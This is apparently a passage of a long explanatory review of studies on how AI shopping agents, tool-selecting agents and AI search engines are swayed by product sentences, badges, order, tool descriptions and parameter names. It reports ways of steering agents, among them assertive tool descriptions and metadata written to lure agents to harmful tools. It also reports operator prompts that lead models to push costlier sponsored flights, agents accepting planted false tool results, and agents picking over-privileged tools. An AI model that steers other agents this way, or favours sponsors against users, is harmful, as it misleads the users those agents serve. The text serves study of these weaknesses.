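The platform decides where a product appears, but buyers supply its ratings, shops award its badges and sellers write its description. An agent that responds to any of these may be using evidence about the product or may be swayed by presentation, and the same few words often contain some of both.

### Ten sentences on two product pages

Cherep and colleagues built ABxLab, a tool that sits between an agent and a web shop and edits each page before the agent reads it. The agent starts with two product pages open in separate browser tabs. Its instructions are to visit both and put the best product in the cart. In two-thirds of the trials, ABxLab adds a sentence under one product's title.

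The study used 1,500 set-ups, combining ten sentences, 50 product pairs and three versions of each trial (no sentence, or the sentence on either product). It tested 17 models on these set-ups at three levels of matching and, with some extra tests, ran more than 80,000 trials.

In the unmatched pairs, the ratings differ by at most 10 points out of 100, and the more expensive product costs at most 50% more than the other. For the next level, Cherep and colleagues picked new pairs with identical ratings. For the last level, they kept those pairs and edited the pages to make the prices identical too.

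The table gives some of the results in percentage points. Each figure is the gap between the two products' choice rates, so an effect of 20 means that agents chose one product in 60% of trials and the other in 40%.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Added sentence | Added sentence, equal ratings | Added sentence, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
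| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 53.1 | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

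The persuasive sentences had a larger effect when the products differed less in merit. With GPT-5, the product with the sentence won 57% of trials on unmatched pairs and 77% on fully matched ones. The clearest evidence comes from comparing pairs with equal ratings to the same pairs with both ratings and prices equal, because only the prices change. Equalizing the prices increased the effect for 16 of the 17 models, although for two of them it only rose from slightly negative to closer to zero.

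Order also tended to matter more when the products were matched. It had a statistically clear effect on four models with unmatched pairs and on 13 with matched ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the product it viewed second grew from 2 points on unmatched pairs to 47 on fully matched ones. There were exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4, whose preference for the second product shrank from 38 to 24 points once prices were also equal.

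Twelve of those 13 models favoured the product they viewed second, whereas agents in the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues favoured products near the top of the page. An ABxLab agent reads one page, takes notes and switches tabs. It therefore often decides with the second product's full page in its context but only its notes on the first, which may explain the difference.

The thirteenth model, GPT-4.1 Nano, chose the product it viewed first in about 96% of fully matched trials, so its near-zero responses to ratings, prices and sentences don't show that it resists persuasion.

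### Which sentences worked

At every level of matching, the most effective sentence named the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site owned by The New York Times. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came next, followed by the claim that the product was a best seller. Effects ranged from negligible to more than 50 points.

"Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price per item, so an agent that chooses the offer may simply be saving the user money. Cherep and colleagues checked this by comparing goods that people use up, such as cookies and cheese, with durable goods such as phones and projectors. A second box of cookies is nearly as useful as the first, but few households need two projectors.

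With ratings and prices equal, the offer added 58 points for consumable goods and 49 for durable ones. The agents distinguished between the two, but far less than a sensible shopper would. They may have been responding mostly to the form of a special offer, although a second durable item, such as a projector, does have some resale value.

### Are agents easier to sway than people?

Cherep and colleagues also recruited 30 people, who each made 50 choices from the unmatched pairs. The added sentence shifted their choices by 9.9 points, the only one of the four human effects that was statistically significant.

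On the same unmatched pairs, nine of the 17 models responded less to persuasive sentences than people did, including o3 (7.7 points) and GPT-5 Mini (8.8). GPT-5 responded slightly more (13.4) and Claude Sonnet 4 far more (37.2). These results contradict the study's conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension it measured.

The human figure is also imprecise. Judging by its significance level, the margin of error is roughly 8 to 10 points either way, so the true human response could be anywhere from near zero to near 20. Six models are clearly above that range: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini.

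GPT-5's 53 points and the human 9.9 are not comparable, because people never saw the matched pairs, on which most models' responses are largest. People might also rely more on a best-seller claim when nothing else separates two products. The participants responded so weakly to price and ratings that some may not have been reading closely. Careless clicking shrinks every effect towards zero, and people choosing products in an online study have less reason to take care than people spending their own money.

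Certain sentences swayed several models more easily than they swayed people. Five models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, followed the Wirecutter sentence almost every time in some conditions. That sentence also seems to account for most of the human effect, so it was the most persuasive cue for both people and models.

### Following ratings

Much of the apparent gap between agents and people comes from ratings. Fourteen models favoured the higher-rated product by more than 30 points, and o4-Mini did so by 81. The study's summary score averages the responses to order, rating, price and persuasive sentences. It is about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 for the models. An agent that reliably picks the better-rated product gets a high score, even though doing so is not necessarily a weakness.

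Following ratings is not in itself a bias, because other buyers' opinions are evidence about which product is best, and finding that product is the agent's task. Cherep and colleagues object that ratings often track objective measures of quality poorly, which is a reason to give them less weight but not to ignore them. An agent should also consider how many people rated the product. In one of the study's transcripts, a headset has a rating of 70% from two reviews, which is very little evidence of its quality.

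A better reason for concern is that the models' choices seem to depend more on which product is ahead than on the size of its lead. In a separate test with wider gaps, even doubling a product's price affected the choices only modestly. Once one product was clearly cheaper, a further price cut had little additional effect.

This looks like a simple rule of taking the higher-rated product, or the cheaper one if the ratings tie. An agent that followed the rule strictly would pay 50% more for one extra rating point out of 100. The jump in price sensitivity when ratings are equal fits the rule but is weak evidence for it, because any careful shopper would rely on price when nothing else differs. The weak response to larger gaps is stronger evidence.

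A smaller test with 20 sets of three products supports the idea that ratings matter most. The highest-rated product had an advantage of 74 to 98 points, depending on the model. The added sentence gave a product an advantage of 25 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and about 5 points with o3, but the o3 effect was not statistically significant.

Six models also did the task with a line about the user's preferences. When the line said the user doesn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of the added sentence nearly vanished and sometimes reversed. When it said the user values them highly, the models followed the sentence almost every time and mostly ignored price and ratings.

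Instructions about cues therefore seem to work much better than the instruction to ignore position did in the mock shop. They may work too well, because the agents treated a preference for expert advice as all-or-nothing, while a person with that preference would probably still limit how much they'd pay for an expert's favourite.

### "Overall Pick" and "Sponsored"

Unlike a sentence in a description, a badge is awarded by the shop. Allouah and colleagues put badges on randomly chosen products in their mock shop. The table shows each badge's effect on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The low-stock figures come from the published coefficients.

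| Model | No badge | "Overall Pick" | "Sponsored" | Low stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 24.3% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 19.9% | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 42.6% | 7.9% | 7.3% |

All three models were more likely to choose a product with the shop's endorsement and less likely to choose an advertised one. The low-stock notice had a statistically clear effect only on Gemini, making it less likely to choose the product.

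The "Overall Pick" badge affected Claude's choices about as much as an extra 0.22 stars in a product's rating. The equivalent was 0.10 stars for GPT-4.1 and 0.35 for Gemini. The badge had slightly less effect than moving the product up a row for Claude and GPT-4.1, but more than five times as much effect for Gemini.

The badges affect the models' choices even without graphics. When the shop sent its products as structured text, with "Overall Pick" as a true-or-false field, the models still strongly favored products with that badge and penalized those marked "Sponsored". Telling the agent that the user was price sensitive substantially reduced its preference for "Overall Pick" products.

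A sponsored listing can increase how often agents choose a product despite the penalty for the "Sponsored" label, because the seller also gets a better position. Suppose a product in the bottom row gets 10% of Claude's choices. Moving it to the top row adds 1.224 to its log-odds and the label subtracts 0.135, so the net gain is 1.089 and its share rises to 24.8%. Without the label, its share would rise to 27.4%.

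Starting from the same 10%, the calculation gives 19.8% for GPT-4.1 but only 10.8% for Gemini, where the label cancels most of a small position effect. These figures cover only moves within a page that the agent sees in full. In a larger shop, a sponsored slot can also show an agent a product it would never have found, which helps explain why sponsored placement was the most damaging mechanism in the CAVEAT marketplaces.

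A sponsor can also influence an agent through the company that runs it. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues put a mild preference for sponsors in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. Most of the leading models tested then recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

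The two results are compatible. In the mock shop, "Sponsored" was information about a listing that the agent was free to discount, whereas the preference in the system prompt came from a party whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. An agent that distrusts advertisements may therefore still promote its operator's sponsors. Maier and colleagues found that a user request of about thirty tokens was enough to stop the sponsored recommendations in 12 models.

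### What a sentence is worth in money

Buecheler and colleagues measured each cue by its price-equivalent, the price premium at which models choose a product with the cue only half the time. Their October 2026 audit tested seven language models on headphones and coffee machines in 113,472 trials. They tested the full set of cues only on GPT-4o, an older model from 2024.

The table gives GPT-4o's results. The second column shows how often it chose the headphones with the sentence when prices were equal, and the other two give price-equivalents as a percentage of the product's price.

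| Sentence added to the product | Chosen at equal price | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 70% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9 | 15.0 |
| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Recommended by audio (or coffee) experts | 100% | 19.8 | 21.6 |
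| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (the other product: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3 | over 26 |

GPT-4o chose headphones whose description mentioned a printed serial number over otherwise equal headphones 99% of the time, about as often as it chose headphones endorsed by audio experts. Choice rate alone doesn't show that the endorsement had more influence. GPT-4o stopped choosing the headphones with the serial number when their price rose by about 2%, but stopped choosing the endorsed ones only when their price rose by about 20%.

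The two measures can rank cues in opposite orders. The low-stock notice won 95% of trials and the "keep it" wording only 72%. But the wording had a price-equivalent about 14 times as large, so a seller who wanted to charge more would choose it.

The wording's price-equivalent seems to be high more because the wording made GPT-4o nearly stop responding to price than because it made the product much more attractive. Each extra percentage point of price lowered the model's log-odds by about 1.1 with no cue, but by only about 0.1 with the two contrasting sentences on the page. Salience theory predicts this kind of change, although Sun and colleagues found no consistent sign of it.

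These price-equivalents are much smaller than those in the mock shop. Allouah and colleagues estimate that an "Overall Pick" badge there would let a seller charge 92% more with Claude Sonnet 4, 65% more with GPT-4.1 and 138% more with Gemini. A shop's badge may influence agents more than a seller's sentence does, but the set-up probably matters more, since a price difference affects the choice much more between two matched products than on a page of varied ones.

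Position shows the same gap. Moving up a row was worth 91% of the price to GPT-4.1 in the mock shop, while being first of two identical products was worth 1.0% to GPT-4o in the audit. A cue's price-equivalent therefore depends on the kind of comparison, and its value in a real shop is probably somewhere between the two sets of figures.

The exact numbers aren't very stable, even within the audit. Rephrasing the request moved the strongest cues by up to about 8 points. The expert endorsement was worth 25.7% when its product came first and 13.1% when it came second. Twelve truthful rewrites of one headphone description, all with the same cues, had price-equivalents from 2.3% to 8.0%. The audit also asked for a one-word answer, so the models couldn't write out a comparison as a shopping agent usually would.

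Buecheler and colleagues also tested a popularity claim, a store associate's recommendation and a low-stock notice in every combination. They found no sign that the cues strengthened or weakened each other, though with six product pairs they could have missed a moderate interaction.

### Information or presentation

Some of these sentences, such as the expert endorsement and the sales claims, would be informative to a buyer if true. GPT-4o's response to the weaker sales claims looks sensible. In the study's example, both headphones already show 4,400 ratings, so the claim that over 1,000 customers chose one of them adds nothing.

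On a coffee machine, a recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6%, but a control recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9%. The two sentences are almost identical in form and sound equally authoritative, so GPT-4o must have been responding mainly to the apparent relevance of the expertise.

A similar check on the best-seller claim gave a less dramatic result. The claim was worth 12.9% on headphones when compared with no sentence, and 10.6% when compared with a neutral sentence of the same length. Most of its effect came from what it said, and a small part may have come from having an extra sentence.

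A relevant claim can still be false, however. The seller can write "recommended by audio experts" without naming any, and the model had no way to check this in the test. "Wirecutter's top pick" is better in this respect because an agent with web access could look it up before relying on it.

Other sentences only change how a fact is presented. For example, the share of buyers who keep a product can be described in terms of satisfied buyers or returns. GPT-4o treated the positive wording as worth about 22% of the price, as much as the expert endorsement. But it was indifferent between "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers", and between a rating of 4.8 out of 5 and one of 9.6 out of 10.

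When both listings give the numbers, a buyer should infer little from the wording, and it is hard to see how the wording could justify GPT-4o's paying a fifth more. A reader could still reasonably infer something, because sellers normally choose the most flattering way to state a fact, so one who brings up returns may be hinting at a problem.

Llama-3.3-70B valued the expert endorsement at 14.0% and the positive wording at zero, so a model can respond to one kind of cue without the other. This is much like how a careful buyer would behave if the endorsement is true.

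### Results on newer models

Buecheler and colleagues tested two fairly recent Claude models in July 2026 and Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, in September. Jev returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table compares these models' price-equivalents for headphones, in percent, with those of GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

| Model | Over 10,000 customers | Over 100,000 customers | Audio experts | Few left in stock | 9 out of 10 keep it |
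|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.4 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0 or less | 7.6 |
| Jev | 2.0 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to sway than GPT-4o on every cue in the table. It avoided the product with the low-stock notice, choosing it in only 19% of trials at equal prices. Both Claude models gave some weight to the "keep it" wording, so presentation alone still influenced them.

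Sonnet 4.6 probably responds less to the expert endorsement than GPT-4o does. Buecheler and colleagues attribute Sonnet 4.6's low figure for the endorsement to a steep response to price, but GPT-4o's response was just as steep, so price sensitivity can't explain the difference between the models. With no cue and a 10% premium, each model picked the more expensive of two identical products in about 1% of trials. At equal prices, Sonnet 4.6 chose the endorsed headphones only 75% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-4o.

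The effects on Sonnet 4.6 varied widely between products, though. The claim of over 10,000 customers had a price-equivalent of 1.8% overall, but the median for the six headphone pairs was 10%, and individual pairs ranged from zero to more than 26%. The claim could therefore be worth far more to some sellers than the overall 1.8%.

Jev's results depended heavily on the format of the data. The claim of over 10,000 customers was worth 2.0% when Jev received the products as ordinary text and 10.8% as a structured object. An audit that uses only one format could miss much of the effect a seller's sentence has in the other.

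In later work with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, Allouah and colleagues again report that a "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of selection and that promotion by the platform raised it significantly.

None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from the CAVEAT marketplaces, where badges and low-stock notices on their own had little effect on GPT-5.6-Sol. But each request in CAVEAT had one clearly best product. ABxLab's results suggest that cues have much more influence when the leading options are nearly equal.

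## Choosing tools from their descriptions

A shopping agent can compare prices, ratings and photographs, while an agent choosing a software tool usually has only text that the tool's provider wrote. Wording can therefore influence the choice more, and the choice can have larger consequences because the tool acts on the user's behalf.

### What the agent sees and what the choice decides

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a colleague, and two of the agent's tools can send email. Li, Qiao and Gao describe how the model receives information about such tools under the Model Context Protocol. The host, the application the user talks to, requests a list of tools from each provider's server. It then gives the model four metadata fields for each tool: the server's name, the tool's name, a description and a parameter list (such as "to", "subject" and "body").

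The model outputs the name of one tool and a value for each input. The host sends these to the provider's server, which runs its own code and returns a result. The choice of tool therefore determines which company's program sends the email and receives the colleague's address and the text of the message. The provider has this data before the model has any result to judge the tool by.

Tool entries also take up room in the context. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had asked for anything. A catalog of thousands has to be cut down before the model sees it. In the usual design, which Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *BiasBusters*, a retrieval program scores each tool by how closely its text matches the request and passes only the top few to the model. A tool's wording can therefore affect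 both whether the model sees the tool and whether the model chooses it.

Retrieval often leaves the right tool off the shortlist an agent sees. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reports that with 3,251 tools, a shortlist of five included a correct one for 64.7% of requests. A longer list omits the right tool less often but makes the choice harder. In a test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools, and 93.1% when a trained program adjusted the length of the list to the request, usually shortening it.

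### Rewriting a description

*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) measured how much a provider gains by rewriting a tool's description. The researchers took requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test that pairs each request with one suitable tool. They added a second tool to each request, with the same interface but an edited description, and tested the two tools in both orders.

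Some edits added assertive phrasing, a claim that the provider actively maintains the tool, a usage example, numerical claims or the names of well-known companies such as OpenAI and Google. Others changed the description's length, tone or language.

Assertive phrasing was the most effective single edit, making GPT-4.1 use the edited tool up to seven times as often as the original. When edits were combined, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. If a model called exactly one tool each time, a ratio of ten to one would mean 91% of calls against 9%. The study counts a tool as used when the model calls it with correct inputs and never with wrong ones, so a model that calls both tools adds to both counts, which pulls the ratio towards one.

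When the edits competed directly against each other on 17 models, assertive phrasing and the combined edit again did best. Faghih and colleagues report that the edits affected larger models and reasoning models much as they affected the others.

Some of the edits would give a careful buyer more useful information than others. Active maintenance is a good reason to choose a tool, if the claim is true, because neglected software tends to break. Assertive phrasing gives almost no information, yet it was the most effective single edit, so much of the result must come from salience. The test favours the edits, though, because the two tools were otherwise identical and the model had little else to go on.

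*Advertising to Agents* found something similar when models chose from five tools. DeepSeek, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked the tool with the most sales-heavy description in every trial, wherever it was in the list. Claude picked it in 47% of trials, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

### Uneven choices among interchangeable tools

Unlike Faghih and colleagues, who wrote the differences between their tools themselves, Blankenstein and colleagues looked for preferences among real listings. They collected ten groups of five tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services. The tools in each group do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or translating text. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that all five tools could handle, and ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once.

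If P_i is the share of choices that tool i receives and K is the number of tools in the group, the study measures bias as

δ = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/K|.

This is the fraction of choices that would have to move to other tools to give every tool an equal share. For shares of 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. With five tools it can't exceed 0.8, the value for a model that always picks the same one. The same formula applied to positions in the list measures position bias, and the study averages the two measures into a combined score.

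| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |

Even moderate-looking combined scores indicate strong bias. A model that always called the same tool would score 0.8 for tool bias and 0 for position bias, or 0.4 combined. A model that always called the first tool in the list would also score 0.4. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini are close to that. Like most of the models, they seem to have picked the same tool wherever it appeared in groups with a clear favourite, and gone by the order of the list in other groups.

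Most of the models also favoured the same tools. Among the tools that convert addresses into map coordinates, some received about ten times as many calls as others.

However, an even split isn't obviously the right ideal. The tool-bias score measures only how unevenly a model chooses, and uneven choices aren't necessarily mistakes. A model that always found the most accurate of the five tools would get the worst possible score. The study didn't compare the tools' speed or accuracy, but the models probably weren't choosing the most accurate tool, since they couldn't see accuracy either.

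### What the favourites had in common

Blankenstein and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which of the 50 tools a model would choose. The best predictor, though a modest one, was how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the requests. The correlation was 0.41 for Qwen, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, though the last is statistically indistinguishable from zero. All seven features together explained less than 40% of the variation for any model.

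The number of promotional words in a listing had correlations of only about 0.1. With 50 tools, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be distinguishable from chance, so the apparent conflict with Faghih and colleagues could be due to chance. Counting words like "efficient" in existing listings is also a much weaker test than adding an assertive sentence to the description of one of two identical tools.

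Scrambling the text gave clearer results. When the study replaced all tool and parameter descriptions with random text, the equivalent of 45% of Gemini's choices moved to other tools. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description moved 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved 34%. In one group the swap reversed the two tools' popularity, while in another it made hardly any difference. Scrambling the tools' names had smaller and less predictable effects.

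Gemini's choices became more uneven when it had nothing meaningful to read, with tool bias rising from about 0.37 to more than 0.42. The study couldn't identify what its choices were based on.

Training data may affect which tool a model chooses. To test this, Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of articles, guides and memos that kept mentioning one tool for identifying languages. That tool's share of choices in its group rose from 0.6% to 12.2% a third of the way through the training, and to 12.8% by the end. This is a twentyfold increase, but still well below the 20% that an even split would give. The study compared the trained model with the original, not with one trained on neutral text, so some of the rise may come from the extra training itself rather than from the mentions of the tool. Even so, a tool that people write about a lot online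 may have an advantage that doesn't show in its listing.

### Changing one field at a time

Real listings differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference a model is responding to. Li, Qiao and Gao built lists of two, three or five tools that differed only in one of the four fields and in a random two-letter suffix on the server name. The five tasks, each with 50 requests, were sending an email, getting the weather, filing an issue (a bug report or request) on the code-sharing site GitHub, placing an order, and proposing a change to someone's code. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning off or at its minimum.

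The variants come from the metadata of 367,174 real MCP tools. Even tools with the same name differ a great deal in their parameters. For example, the 169 distinct tools called "send_email" use 78 different parameter sets, and only 15% of the tools use the most common set.

Changes to the parameter list had the largest effects. In the three-tool lists, the median coefficient was 3.82 for parameters and 1.48 for server names. A coefficient of 3.82 multiplies the odds of choosing the favoured version over the other by about 46, and 1.48 multiplies them by about four. Fuller descriptions, which explained the inputs, had a clear positive effect in 21 of 30 combinations of task and model, and no clear negative effects. Tool names had a clear effect in only 6 of 29.

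*BiasBusters* found the opposite for parameters, which mattered least of everything it scrambled. But it scrambled parameter descriptions, whereas Li, Qiao and Gao changed parameter names and how a tool groups its parameters.

The email task shows how much a single name can matter. In each row of the table, the model chooses between two tools that differ only as described. The last column gives the range across the five models.

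| Difference between the tools | User asks to copy someone in | Chose the changed tool |
|---|---|---|
| "to" renamed "recipient_id" | no | 1–10% |
| "to" renamed "receiver" | no | 35–51% |
| "body" renamed "text" | no | 46–55% |
| "to" renamed "recipient_id", with both tools explaining each input | no | 40–50% |
| Optional "cc" input added | no | 45–63% |
| Optional "cc" input added | yes | 100% |
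| "cc" added and "to" renamed "recipient_id" | no | 3–25% |
| "cc" added and "to" renamed "recipient_id" | yes | 53–100% |

A tool that used "receiver" stayed competitive even though the word never appears in the requests, so the models weren't simply choosing familiar words. The penalty for "recipient_id" more likely arose because the name suggests an internal identification number, while the user has supplied an email address. The penalty mostly disappeared once both tools specified that the input was an email address.

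When the user wants to copy someone in, only one of the tools can do it. Every model chose that tool when its recipient field was named "to", even if it was listed second. When the field was named "recipient_id", Gemini and Qwen still always chose the tool, but GPT, Claude and DeepSeek chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the other trials, they picked a tool that had no field for the person being copied in. Their caution about "recipient_id" looked reasonable when the two tools were equal, but here it led them to choose the wrong tool.

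### Preferring the odd one out

Descriptions affected choices differently from parameters. In the email task with three tools, Gemini strongly favoured the fuller description when only one tool had it (coefficient 3.50), but favoured the brief one when two tools had the fuller one (−1.83). Its preference reversed in the same way with five tools. GPT and DeepSeek favoured the fuller description when it was in the minority and showed no clear preference otherwise.

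Gemini seems to prefer whichever entry differs from the rest, which is a preference for salience. If it were using a fuller description to judge whether a tool fits, that description should still help when a second tool has one too. Gemini's preference appeared in only one task, so it may not hold in general. The preference for certain parameters, by contrast, was about the same whether most of the tools had them or only a few.

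### Order among tools

When tools differed only in name, models tended to pick the first one from longer lists as well as from pairs. In the three-tool GitHub task, every model except Gemini picked the first tool in 79% to 96% of such trials.

Order mattered less when the listings differed in several ways. Li, Qiao and Gao also ran the email task with two tools that differed in all four fields at once. In four models, being listed first multiplied a tool's odds of being chosen by 2 to 12, depending on the model, while having the better parameter names multiplied them by 16 to 90. These ranges exclude Claude, whose estimates were too imprecise.

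Being listed first doesn't always help a tool. In *Advertising to Agents*, one small model that normally favoured the first of two tools strongly favoured the second when one listing contained both praise and a limit too small for the request. A host can shuffle its list so that one provider doesn't always benefit, but each of the agent's choices will still depend on order.

### Bias or evidence of fit

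If two tools are equally good, the user loses nothing when an agent prefers one of them. But suppose one tool succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. An agent that always picks the first tool in a shuffled list will succeed 85% of the time, the same as if it chose at random and five points less than if it always chose the better tool. If the weaker tool has the more attractive description, the agent may use it every time and succeed only 80% of the time. A preference for attractive descriptions is more worrying than a preference for the first tool listed, because providers control their descriptions.

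Some of the apparent bias is good judgment. For the GitHub task, one version of the tool listed four inputs (owner, repository, title and text), while the other accepted a single unrestricted bundle of data without stating what to put in it. Models chose the version with separate inputs in 93% to 100% of trials. Li, Qiao and Gao count both versions as able to serve the request, but a model that picks the second has to guess what data to supply, so I would avoid it too, as would most programmers.

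The order-placing task is a better test of whether grouping itself matters, because both versions of the tool spelled out the same three inputs. The preference was less consistent there. When choosing between two tools, GPT picked the one with separate inputs in 97% of trials, Claude in 76% and Gemini in 44%.

The code-change task supports the same conclusion. One tool asked for a repository's owner and name separately, and the other asked for them in a single field. When the request also gave them as a single path, the preference for separate fields shrank for all five models, and Qwen switched to the single field. The models' choices depended at least partly on whether the user's information fit the tool's input fields.

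A parameter list is therefore often evidence about a tool's merit, even though its purpose is to tell the agent how to call the tool. It is also a little harder to fake than a claim to be the best tool available, because a provider who renames an input has to change the code to accept the new name, while adding the claim only requires editing the description.

### Where the user can lose

The most direct harm comes from differences in quality between tools. Tang and colleagues ran ten Amazon data tools before letting agents choose among them, and the tools differed widely. Tools also vary in speed. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) timed 270 calls to three search providers and found that their patterns of delay differed, although every call succeeded.

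Agents may be poor at noticing when they have chosen an unreliable tool. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models plausible but false results from their tools. On average, the models adopted the false result more than a third of the time for every kind of tool tested, and 68% of the time for web search. The false results often replaced correct answers that the models had given without a tool. The study used planted errors, so it doesn't show how often real tools are wrong.

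Tools that do the same job can also differ in price. Blankenstein and colleagues cite a recommended minimum price on RapidAPI of $0.00003 per call. At that rate, 10,000 calls cost 30 cents, so the price of the cheapest tools hardly matters to a single user. Price matters more to providers, whose income depends on the number of calls, and to users of expensive services. None of the four fields is meant for prices, so an agent can compare prices only if providers mention them in their descriptions.

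The choice between two tools that work equally well can still affect privacy, because the provider receives whatever the agent enters. One provider may delete this data immediately while another may keep it, and the agent can't tell which from the parameter list. None of these experiments measured whether agents take this into account.

An agent creates a security risk when it chooses a tool with more power than the task needs, such as one that can delete files when the agent only has to read them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many mainstream models choose such tools when a less powerful one would do, or switch to them after a temporary failure. The tests used simulated tools, so they measured the models' choices but not the resulting damage. A provider can also write metadata to lure agents to a harmful tool, and agents that are easily swayed by wording are more vulnerable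 to this.

Better metadata partly helps agents avoid overly powerful tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a field stating how much power each tool has. This reduced the selection of overly powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Irrelevant information in the same format did not reduce it, so the models were responding to the field's content and not just its presence. On most models, though, the field mainly delayed the switch to a more powerful tool until the agent had tried the standard ones.

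## Choosing sources and brands in AI search

An agent that answers questions from the web also depends on a shortlist, but here the model writes the searches that produce it. A page can drop out when the model rewrites the user's question as search queries, when the retrieval system ranks the results, or when the model chooses what to cite. The model can also name a brand in its answer without drawing on any page.

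In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) followed this process in ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Over the 90 days ending on September 21, 2026, they collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Most of the answers came from 651 questions about US home internet, a market with a few large brands. The rest came from 55 questions about a niche market, software that helps architecture, engineering and construction firms write proposals. They used small models, including GPT-5.4 nano for ChatGPT and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for Gemini, so the results may not hold for the larger models that many people use.

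An answer shows which pages the engine cited but not which ones it found and left out. Chen and Koudas therefore reran the home internet questions 13 times on the ChatGPT and Gemini models through their developer interfaces. ChatGPT's interface returns the model's search queries and the ranked list of pages they produced. All 22,315 web addresses that ChatGPT cited in these runs came from its own searches, not from memory.

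### The searches the model writes

ChatGPT's model turned each question into about four keyword queries, which kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries, and 28% included a brand that the user hadn't mentioned. Gemini's model turned each question into about three sub-questions, which stayed closer to the original, and added a brand to only 5% of them.

Familiarity already matters when the model writes its search queries. Chen and Koudas asked the models, with search turned off, which brands they would recommend for each question. ChatGPT's model added a brand to its queries in 67% of cases when it had recommended that brand from memory, and in 11% otherwise. A query that names a brand is likely to return pages about it, so a well-known brand can gain an advantage before the model reads any results. Well-known brands also tend to be larger and have more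 written about them, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap. In the niche market, where the model knew few of the vendors, it added brands to only 3% of its queries and picked up vendors' names from the first round of results.

Two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 2.7% of their search queries and 15% of their cited pages, so a company that asks ChatGPT one question once learns very little about how often ChatGPT cites it.

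Ranking well in ordinary search doesn't guarantee that an AI search engine will retrieve a page. Of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, although about half came from websites that did appear there. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that 37% of the domains in AI search results were absent from traditional ones.

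ChatGPT's ranking of a page correlates more with how closely the page matches the queries in meaning (0.20) than in wording (0.08). Both correlations are weak, so most of the ranking must come from signals that outsiders can't observe.

### From 26 pages to three citations

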